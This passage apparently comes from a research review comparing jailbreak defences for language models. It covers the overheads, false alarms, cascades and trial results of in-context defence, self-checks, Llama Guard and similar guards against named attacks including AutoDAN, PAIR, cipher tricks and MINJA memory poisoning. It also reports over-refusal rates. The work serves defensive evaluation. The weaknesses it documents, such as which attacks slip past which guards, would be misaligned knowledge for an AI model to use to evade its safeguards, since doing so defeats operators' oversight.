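| Check every 50 tokens, no caching | 5,750 | 50 | 1.2 s | 10.3 s |
| Check every 50 tokens, with caching | 800 | 50 | 1.2 s | 10.2 s |

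Checking the finished response adds little to the total time needed to produce an answer, but it delays the first visible word by about ten seconds. This delay matters to a person watching the screen, but not to a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue.

Checking the response in chunks of 50 tokens cuts the wait for the first words to 1.2 seconds. As with SentGuard, the model keeps writing during each check, so the rest of the text arrives at nearly its usual pace. Smaller chunks would shorten the initial wait but give the guard less context for its early checks.

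The order is the same when cost is measured in money. Suppose a written token costs five times as much as a read one. The undefended call then costs 300 + 5 × 500 = 2,800 units. ICD adds 120 units, or 4%, and a check by the same model adds 825, or 29%. If a guard model costs a tenth as much per token, the check adds about 3%. For real systems, Wei's team measured about 2% more time for ICD on Vicuna, while Sharma and colleagues reported 23.7% more computation for their pair of classifiers.

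### Measured overheads

Xu and colleagues measured the overhead that several defences add to each model call. These defences include Hidden State Guard, which classifies a prompt from a model's internal activations, and Aligner, a second model that rewrites each response.

| Defence | Acts on | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | Prompt | 87 | 0 | 1.36 s |
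| Hidden State Guard | Prompt | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.23 s |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.82 s |
| Aligner | Response | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.68 s |

Xu and colleagues classify Llama Guard as a filter that acts before the model answers, so the 636 tokens almost certainly do not include the response. A response check on the worked example would process 500 more tokens.

Some of the other figures are less certain because the paper's text and table disagree. Self-Reminder adds under 50 tokens per round according to the text, but the table lists 87. The paper defines overhead as the change in total tokens, including those the model writes, so the reminder may also have made the answers longer. Attacks that take several rounds would repeat the reminder, which could also explain the difference. For Aligner, the text gives more than 4,000 tokens and the table 2,279.

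Longer answers would also explain why Self-Reminder took more time than Llama Guard while adding a seventh as many tokens, since writing about 40 extra tokens could easily take a second. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, however, calls with Self-Reminder were faster than calls with no defence, taking 3.4 seconds rather than 4.2 on one model and 2.4 rather than 3.1 on the other. The test prompts were attacks, and a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, so there is no reason to expect the same saving on harmless requests.

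Xu and colleagues conclude that early detection takes less computation than fixing a response afterwards. They compared guards that only read text with a model that rewrites responses, so their result is weak evidence about response checks that only give a verdict. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed the same guards before and after the response, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model.

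| Guard | Time on prompts | Time on responses | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.71 s | 0.82 s | 22 GB |
| WildGuard | 4.77 s | 4.76 s | 23 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 11.90 s | 13.14 s | 15 GB |
| SelfGrader | 0.77 s | – | 0.6 GB |

The guard's position made little difference to its running time. These figures seem to exclude the wait for the response, since the undefended model alone took 0.86 seconds. The amount of text the guard writes has a much larger effect, as GuardReasoner's times show. Self-checks vary in running time for the same reason, and Mia and colleagues found that a self-check caused the longest delays of the defences they tested.

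SelfGrader, the paper's own method, checks prompts without generating text. It prompts the protected model to grade a request from 0 to 100, once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness, and computes a score from the probabilities of the possible grades. Because it reuses the protected model, it needs only about 640 MB of extra memory.

Memory figures are hard to compare across studies. Llama Guard used 15 GB in one study and 22 GB in another. GuardReasoner needed the least memory of the three separate guards here, but the most in the tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues. Memory use depends on the software, the guard's size and the precision of its parameters.

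The percentage by which a guard slows a model also depends on the model's size. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that a detector for image-and-text models added 17.6% to the running time of a 2-billion-parameter model but 9.4% to that of a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the smaller percentage to the detector's nearly constant overhead, although the added time rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds.

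### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the model answers them all. A response check detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| | Responses | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The check stops 900 harmful responses and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve blocks are mistakes. If π is the share of harmful responses, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

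π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Better detection would do little to fix this. Even if the check caught every harmful response, it would stop only 100 more, and the 9,990 mistakes would remain. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and a false-alarm rate that low would produce about 500 mistakes. However, that system covers only a few kinds of weapon, and a guard with a broader policy can make mistakes in many more ways.

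When the model is well aligned, a larger share of the responses the check blocks are harmless. If the model itself refuses 80% of 1,000 harmful requests, only 200 harmful responses reach the check, which stops 180 of them but still blocks nearly 10,000 harmless ones. The check may be worth having anyway if those 180 responses would have done enough damage.

ICD causes false refusals too, although it has no explicit alarm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues sent everyday requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, to several models. Their self-check is the yes-or-no question from LLM Self Defense, and Llama Guard checked responses. These are the percentages of harmless requests that received a full refusal, for the five models with complete results:

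| Model | No defence | ICD | Llama Guard | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| *Average* | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

On a million requests, these averages would mean about 15,000 extra refusals with ICD, 6,000 with Llama Guard and 24,000 with the self-check. These estimates are rough because the samples were probably small. The paper describes 1,000 requests, but its percentages differ by steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 requests per model, so the increase with Llama Guard could easily be chance.

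The self-check did worse on XSTest, where it raised full refusals from 4.8% to 19.2% on Llama and from 8.0% to 21.6% on Qwen2. On the same test, ICD raised full refusals from 6.8% to 11.7% on a DeepSeek model and lowered them slightly on Qwen2.

Specialist questions may be a bigger problem for guards. With Llama Guard in place, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice health questions fell from 53% to 15%, and on law questions from 31% to 9%, while its maths score didn't change. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the guard may have blocked nearly all the health and law questions, and the scoring program picked a random answer whenever it found none. But Self-Reminder, which blocks nothing, produced the same two scores on Llama, so the drop may instead come from how the program extracted the answers. An operator of a medical or legal service should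 test a general-purpose guard on questions from its field before relying on it.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap test on everything and a costly one only on the doubtful cases. If the cheap test costs *c*₁, the costly one *c*₂, and a share *e* of cases goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so reducing its compute saves more than sending on fewer cases. This is why their later system, which replaced the first stage with a probe that needs almost no compute, used so much less.

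#### GuardChain

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests GuardChain, a cascade that screens prompts but not responses. GuardChain first checks each prompt against fixed text patterns. If these don't settle the matter, the prompt goes to LightGBM, a set of decision trees that uses word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. LightGBM scores the prompt from 0 to 1. GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35, and passes the rest to Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics card.

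Majhi and colleagues priced LightGBM at $2.77 per million requests and Mamba at $6.80, assuming that each machine handles one request at a time. A graphics card can process many at once, so the real gap is probably smaller.

The next table shows F1 scores, with the average time per prompt in brackets.

| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | Cascade | Share reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
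| Familiar attack collections | 0.968 (49 ms) | 0.960 (24 ms) | 0.911 (33 ms) | 1.9% |
| The same, with altered spelling | 0.948 (66 ms) | 0.927 (24 ms) | 0.942 (39 ms) | 3.8% |
| New attack collections | 0.412 (49 ms) | 0.981 (24 ms) | 0.573 (43 ms) | 20.3% |

On familiar attacks, the cascade was less accurate than either of its main parts and slower than Mamba alone. The text patterns seem to have caused the drop in accuracy, because adding them to LightGBM alone lowered its score to 0.909.

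On the new collections, LightGBM confidently labelled 72% of attacks harmless, so the cascade never passed them to Mamba. A cascade works only if its first test gives uncertain scores when it is wrong, but a test that counts words can give a confident score to an attack that uses unfamiliar ones. Widening the range treated as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the cascade's score from 0.478 to 0.573, still far below Mamba's.

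Because 97% of the prompts in that test were attacks, flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985, slightly more than Mamba's 0.981. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, a rate that would make it unusable on real traffic. It is also unclear whether Mamba's training data included prompts from the collections used in the test. Another model, Gemma, scored 0.997 on this test when its training data included such prompts, but 0.795 after training on other collections.

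#### Cascades for responses

A cascade that checks responses would need a different first stage. Word frequencies can identify familiar jailbreak templates, but responses vary with the subject, and the harm may lie in a few technical details. A probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' final system would probably work better.

Checking a response requires a new decision as each chunk arrives, rather than the single decision needed for a prompt. If each of ten chunks had an independent 2% chance of looking doubtful, about 18% of responses would go at least once to the second stage, which takes more computing. Users would notice a pause only in those responses. The operator could avoid this pause by letting the text continue while the second stage runs, at the risk of showing a few more harmful words.

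## Trials of both defences on the same models

Most trials of ICD and of response checks have used different models, attacks and judges, so their results are weak evidence of which defence works better. Mia and colleagues ran both in the same system for their September 2026 comparison, along with 14 other defences and an undefended baseline.

### How the comparison worked

The test system was an agent that could search, call tools and store notes in a memory before writing its final response. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the tools in every test. The final response came either from the same model, which reasons before it answers, or from Llama-3.1-8B.

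Both models were tested on every request in XSTest, harmless and harmful, with no jailbreak. The jailbreak test ran nine attacks on Llama only, using the first 50 requests in AdvBench. Six of the attacks were AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, GCG, a cipher attack and DeepInception. The other three were CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task; ICA, a short version of the many-shot attack; and Jailbroken, a set of simple tricks from an early study of why safety training fails.

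GPT-5-mini judged the responses. It counted an attack as successful if the response gave usable help, such as instructions, code or specific methods, and unsuccessful if the response was a refusal or discussed the subject only in general terms. The researchers checked its verdicts in the jailbreak test by hand.

#### What "Self Eval" inspects

One of the 16 defences is called Self Eval and is not defined, but it is almost certainly a response check. Mia and colleagues list LLM Self Defense, the yes-or-no check by Phute and colleagues, among the methods that inspect a response before its release. *GUARD-SLM*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026), describes self-evaluation as a check on generated output and cites LLM Self Defense for it. Self Eval also added 0.9 seconds to the final response on both models, about as long as a very short verdict might take.

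It is less clear whether the checker was also given the request. Phute's version leaves the request out, but some of the self-checks in Brown and colleagues' tests include it.

### Results for each attack

The table gives attack success rates on Llama as percentages. It includes Self-Reminder, which puts a written instruction around the request, and PARDEN, in which the model tries to repeat its own response.

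| Attack | No defence | ICD | Self Eval | Self-Reminder | PARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76 | 66 | 44 | 20 | 0 |
| PAIR | 22 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| TAP | 40 | 24 | 38 | 6 | 16 |
| GCG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cipher | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | 42 | 16 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 62 | 46 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbroken | 22 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
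| *Average* | 34.0 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 5.3 |

ICD stopped about two-fifths of the attacks that worked on the undefended model, and Self Eval stopped almost half. Most of the other defences did much better. Ranked from lowest to highest average attack success, Self Eval came 13th of the 16 and ICD came 15th.

Self Eval did better against AutoDAN, CodeChameleon and PAIR, while ICD did better against TAP, DeepInception and Jailbroken. Self Eval may have done worse against DeepInception because the answer can come wrapped in a story, which would make the harm harder to recognise in the response. This is only a guess, because Mia and colleagues do not analyse the misses.

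The remaining three attacks don't show which of the two defences is better. GCG never worked on undefended Llama, and ICA worked once. This may put ICD at a disadvantage, since its best results in the original trial were against transferred GCG suffixes. The cipher attack's success rate fell from 40% to zero under 14 of the 16 defences. These defences work in very different ways, so almost any change would probably have broken the attack in this setup.

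Mia and colleagues do not say whether they ran PAIR and TAP, which rewrite their prompts after each refusal, against each defended system or only against the undefended one. The table therefore can't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who prepares for it.

#### Is the gap between the averages real?

ICD let through 91 of 450 attacks and Self Eval let through 80, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is

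√((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

With rates of 0.202 and 0.178 and *n* = 450, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.4-point gap. A 95% range for the true difference runs from about 3 points in ICD's favour to about 8 in Self Eval's. The range is approximate because the attempts reuse the same 50 requests and so aren't fully independent, but the two defences are practically tied.

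The choice of attacks matters as much as chance does. Without AutoDAN, both defences average exactly 14.5%.

The result for each attack rests on only 50 attempts, and at these rates a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be luck. Self Eval's leads on AutoDAN (22 points) and CodeChameleon (24 points) are larger than that, but none of ICD's individual leads is. Across TAP, DeepInception and Jailbroken combined, 25 attempts succeeded against ICD and 42 against Self Eval. This is stronger evidence for ICD, although choosing the group after seeing the results exaggerates it.

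A trial would need roughly 2,000 attempts per defence to separate two defences this close, more than four times as many as here. Large-scale tests are possible. *PandaGuard* (2025) introduced a framework with 19 attacks and 12 defences, and used more than 3 billion tokens to evaluate 49 models.

### Over-refusal, time and tokens

The next table gives the XSTest results for both models. Mia and colleagues count partial refusals of harmless requests as over-refusal, so their rates are higher than if they had counted only full refusals. Time and tokens are averages per request for the whole agent, including its choice of tools.

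| Final model | Defence | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 8.0% | 2.5% | 13.6 s | 298 |
| | ICD | 7.2% | 2.0% | 13.3 s | 506 |
| | Self Eval | 5.2% | 3.5% | 14.4 s | 297 |
| | Self-Reminder | 22.0% | 2.0% | 14.7 s | 321 |
| | PARDEN | 17.6% | 2.5% | 123.3 s | 300 |
| Qwen | None | 2.4% | 3.7% | 72.4 s | 2,286 |
| | ICD | 7.6% | 0.5% | 79.3 s | 2,756 |
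| | Self Eval | 4.4% | 1.6% | 73.3 s | 2,281 |
| | Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 1.0% | 67.4 s | 2,281 |
| | PARDEN | 50.0% | 44.3% | 91.9 s | 614 |

On Llama, neither ICD nor Self Eval had a measurable effect on over-refusal. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 8.0% to 5.2% with Self Eval, but the check can't have caused this because it only blocks responses. The model presumably wrote new responses for each defence, and that alone can change the rate by 3 points. On Qwen, ICD raised the number of harmless requests refused from 6 to 19 out of 250, which is harder to attribute to chance. Self Eval raised it to 11.

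Self-Reminder kept attack success low on Llama but made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Qwen refused a much smaller share with Self-Reminder, and the rated quality of its answers rose. A third approach, SafeProbing, reads signals from inside the model during generation and avoided the trade-off on Llama, where it let through 5.1% of the jailbreaks and refused 6.4% of the harmless requests. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and it nearly doubled Qwen's response time.

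#### PARDEN's strange results

PARDEN has the lowest average attack success rate in the jailbreak table, but its XSTest results cast doubt on whether it ran correctly. With Qwen, it refused half of the harmless requests and raised the share of harmful requests answered from 3.7% to 44.3%. A check that only releases a response or replaces it with a refusal can't raise that share, except by a few points through chance variation.

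The scores for answer quality are consistent with this. On Llama, PARDEN's refusal rate on harmless requests was about 10 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, but its average usefulness score was 37 points lower, at 38.8 compared with 76.0. If the system had released the other answers unchanged, the score should have fallen by only about 10 points. Users may have received the model's attempted copy instead of the original answer, or only part of it. Zhang and colleagues designed PARDEN to release the original answer, and they reported far fewer false alarms on Llama 2. The 5.3% figure may therefore come from a faulty version of PARDEN whose answers were often useless to both attackers and ordinary users.

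#### Where the extra tokens come from

ICD added 208 tokens per request on Llama, presumably the demonstrations, and had no visible effect on the time. On Qwen it added 470 tokens and about 7 seconds. Reasoning accounts for 248 of Qwen's extra tokens, which leaves 222 for the demonstrations, close to the Llama figure. At Qwen's implied speed of about 36 tokens per second, generating 248 more tokens would take about 7 seconds. So the demonstrations take almost no time to process, but they seem to make a reasoning model generate more reasoning, a delay that could not have shown up in trials on older models.

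The token counts for Self Eval are less trustworthy. On Qwen, Self Eval and Self-Reminder have identical averages for both total tokens (2,281.00) and reasoning tokens (1,059.25). The defences work so differently that a coincidence is unlikely, so one row may be a copying error. On Llama, Self Eval's total is slightly below the undefended model's. Reading the response to check it should add tokens, so the count probably leaves out the check.

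#### The overall ranking

Mia and colleagues combine security, usefulness and efficiency into a score out of 100. Self-Reminder scores highest on Qwen, with 86.8. On Llama, Self Eval scores highest with 97.1, followed by no defence at all with 96.5, then ICD and SafeProbing with 96.2.

The security part of this score uses only the plain XSTest requests, which both models nearly always refuse even without a defence, so the undefended Llama can come second although about a third of the jailbreaks worked on it. The ranking suits an operator who expects few deliberate attacks, but the attack table is a better guide for anyone more worried about jailbreaks.

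### Results inside an agent

Mia and colleagues also examined what happens before the final response. They used harmful multi-step agent tasks from the AgentHarm collection, with Llama writing the final response. AgenticRed improves its jailbreak prompts automatically over many rounds. MINJA uses ordinary-looking queries to plant harmful records in the agent's memory. TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps and revises them using the agent's feedback.

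GPT-5-mini judged the agent's plans and memory as well as its final responses. The "unsafe earlier stage" column refers to the planning stage for AgenticRed and TRACE and the memory stage for MINJA.

| Attack | Defence | Harmful final responses | Unsafe earlier stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed | None | 25.0% | 35.1% | 338 s |
| | ICD | 19.2% | 30.2% | 343 s |
| | Self Eval | 0% | 26.1% | 573 s |
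| MINJA | None | 17.3% | 93.2% | 33 s |
| | ICD | 13.5% | 91.3% | 34 s |
| | Self Eval | 0% | 95.7% | 104 s |
| TRACE | None | 11.5% | 91.5% | 122 s |
| | ICD | 15.4% | 93.3% | 133 s |
| | Self Eval | 0% | 93.6% | 503 s |

Self Eval blocked every harmful final response. The percentages are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, so the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 6%. The result is far better than its 17.8% in the jailbreak test, but the tasks and attacks differ too much between the two tests to identify the reason.

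ICD had little effect. The number of harmful responses out of 52 went from 13 to 10 under AgenticRed, from 9 to 7 under MINJA and from 6 to 8 under TRACE. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Both defences left most of the agent's earlier work unprotected. Under TRACE, over 90% of plans were unsafe with either defence. Self Eval checks the final response, so it has no control over earlier steps. With Self Eval in place, GPT-5-mini still classed 60% of task-related tool interactions as unsafe under AgenticRed and 79% under TRACE.

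Poisoned memory creates a different problem because it persists. MINJA's planted records came back into the agent's context in every test, whichever defence was running. A response check would have to catch their effects each time, while an operator would need to remove the records only once.

The final response can be a misleading measure of an attack. Agents facing TRACE gave slightly fewer harmful final responses than agents facing no attack (11.5% compared with 13.5%), but the share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%.

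#### The increase in delay

Self Eval added less than a second on XSTest but 381 seconds under TRACE, which is too long for a single short verdict. AgenticRed and TRACE both respond to failure, so a blocked response may have set off further rounds of attack that were included in the recorded time. That may not explain why MINJA's time also tripled, since MINJA doesn't evolve its prompts in the same way. The agent may also have run the check more than once per task, or tried again after a block. Mia and colleagues don't explain the delay, and ordinary users may not wait as long.

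### ICD and self-checks in papers on rival defences

Two other trials from 2026 used some of the same defences as baselines for a new method. Results for such baselines call for caution, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they hope to beat.

Mia, Molto and colleagues published the first in March. Their method, GUARD-SLM, classifies a prompt from the model's internal activations before the model answers. They compared it with seven other defences on Llama-2-7B, using HarmBench requests, the same nine kinds of attack as in September and GPT-4o as the judge. ICD did much better than the self-check:

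| Attack | ICD | Self-check | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| PAIR | 0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| TAP | 0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Cipher | 5.0% | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| DeepInception | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon | 0% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| *Average of all nine* | 0.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% |

The averages are calculated from the paper's figures. GUARD-SLM, the paper's own method, averaged 0.1%. ICD came close to that, so any bias against the baselines can't have hurt ICD much.

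The model probably explains part of the contrast with September, since Llama 2 was also the open model on which ICD did best against PAIR in Wei and colleagues' original trial. The demonstrations also differed. ICD added 805 tokens in the March trial but only 208 on the newer Llama, so the March version used either more examples or much longer ones. The longer prompt may have caused more over-refusal, but the main comparison covers only attack success, tokens and time.

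The self-check did worst on CodeChameleon and the cipher attack, as one would expect if the model has trouble recognising harm in code or encoded text. It was also slow, averaging 8.24 seconds compared with 1.13 for ICD. The number of attacks each defence stopped can't be calculated, because the paper's undefended rates come from AdvBench requests and a different judge.

*DoubtProbe*, from June, reports much weaker results for ICD. Its method converts a request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary and looks for missing content. A second check examines the original request for harm. The main tests used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and attack prompts prepared in advance. The average attack success rate over nine sets of prompts was 23.7% with no defence, 20.1% with ICD, 11.4% with the original Self-Reminder and 9.7% with an optimised version of it.

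ICD's small improvement came mainly from jailbreaks found by random search. It cut their success rate from 83% to 60%, which accounts for about 70% of the drop in the average. Yeo and colleagues also recorded ICD's best result against random search, though on only one of their three models. On PAIR's prompts, attack success rose with ICD from 45.1% to 48.8%, a difference of three prompts out of 82.

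ICD at least interfered little with harmless use in this trial. It refused 0.9% of ordinary instructions and none of the harmless ones that looked suspicious, and it added 15.6% to the response time. The delay is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten prompts, each timed three times.

The results for some of the other baselines look wrong. Llama Guard 3 blocked 83% of ordinary instructions, and SmoothLLM blocked 95%. In Mia and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM refused only 10% of harmless requests, even though those requests were chosen to look suspicious. The high block rates suggest a problem in how *DoubtProbe* set up the baselines or converted their output into a decision to pass or block. ICD needs no conversion, so its figures may be unaffected. The trial did not include a self-check on responses. The nearest equivalent was SelfDefend, in which a second model examines the request.

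| Trial | Model | No defence | ICD | Self-check | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-SLM, March | Llama-2-7B | No matching figure | 0.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| *DoubtProbe*, June | Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 20.1% | Not tested | 9.7–11.4% |
| Mia and colleagues, September | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 20.2% | 17.8% | 6.4% |

Self-Reminder beat ICD on the two newer models, as it did in most of Yeo and colleagues' tests. Oddly, a written instruction did better than examples of the behaviour it asks for. Safety training may have taught newer models to respond strongly to such instructions, but none of these trials tested this.

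### What combining the defences could gain

ICD acts before the model answers and a self-check acts afterwards, so an operator could easily use both. But none of the three trials tested them together. Mia and colleagues ran one defence at a time, and both checks in *DoubtProbe* examine the request.

AutoDAN's success rate against both defences together can't be found by multiplying its rates against each one, which were 66% with ICD and 44% with Self Eval. The product, 29%, would be correct if the defences failed independently, meaning that an attack's success against one didn't affect its chances against the other. They can't be independent, because both rates already include the 24% of attempts that the model refuses with no defence, and multiplying the rates counts those refusals twice.

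Of the 50 AutoDAN attempts, 38 succeeded without a defence, 33 with ICD and 22 with Self Eval. Suppose that a defence never causes a new attack to succeed. Then ICD stopped 5 attacks and Self Eval stopped 16. If these were all different attacks, the pair would stop 21 and leave 17, or 34%. If Self Eval had already stopped all 5 of ICD's, the pair would leave 22, or 44%. Multiplying the success rates under each defence, 66% and 44%, gives 29%, which is too low because the best possible result under this assumption is 34%.

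A more reasonable estimate uses the check's miss rate. Self Eval missed 22 of the 38 harmful responses, or 58%. If it also missed 58% of the 33 that the model wrote despite ICD, about 19 would reach the user, or 38%. As a formula, with *a*₀ for the undefended success rate, *a*₁ for ICD's and *a*₂ for the check's,

combined rate = *a*₁ × *a*₂ / *a*₀.

The table covers the other attacks, using the same reasoning. GCG, the cipher attack and ICA are at zero throughout, so the table includes them only in the average.

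| Attack | Best case | Same miss rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 34% | 38% | 44% |
| PAIR | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| TAP | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| DeepInception | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| CodeChameleon | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Jailbroken | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| *Average of all nine* | 8.7% | 11.7% | 14.0% |

On these assumptions, the two defences together would do better than either alone, because each works against some attacks on which the other is weak. Simple multiplication would give an average of 6.3%, about the same as Self-Reminder's 6.4%. The more careful estimate is nearly twice as high, and even the best case is above Self-Reminder's rate.

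The pair might still be preferable for an operator who can't accept Self-Reminder's 22% over-refusal on Llama, since neither ICD nor Self Eval increased over-refusal there. On Qwen, the pair's over-refusal is between 7.6% and 9.6% by the same counting argument.

The actual combined rate could fall outside these ranges. Responses vary between runs, so a defended model sometimes complies where the undefended one refused. More importantly, ICD changes which harmful responses reach the check. If its demonstrations stop mainly the blatant requests, the remaining harmful responses will be better disguised, and the check will miss a larger share of them. The demonstrations might also lead the model to add warnings to a harmful answer, which could make it look safer to the checker. An attacker who knows about both defences can also search for prompts that get past both.

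Tests of other combined defences have had mixed results. Anthropic's response classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past its prompt classifier, but in the trial by Wang, Yang and colleagues, adding refusal examples to a good system prompt often made attacks more successful. A small but useful first test of ICD with a self-check would be to give the checker the 33 harmful responses that AutoDAN obtained despite ICD and count how many it misses. If it misses well over 19, the two defences tend to fail on the same attacks.
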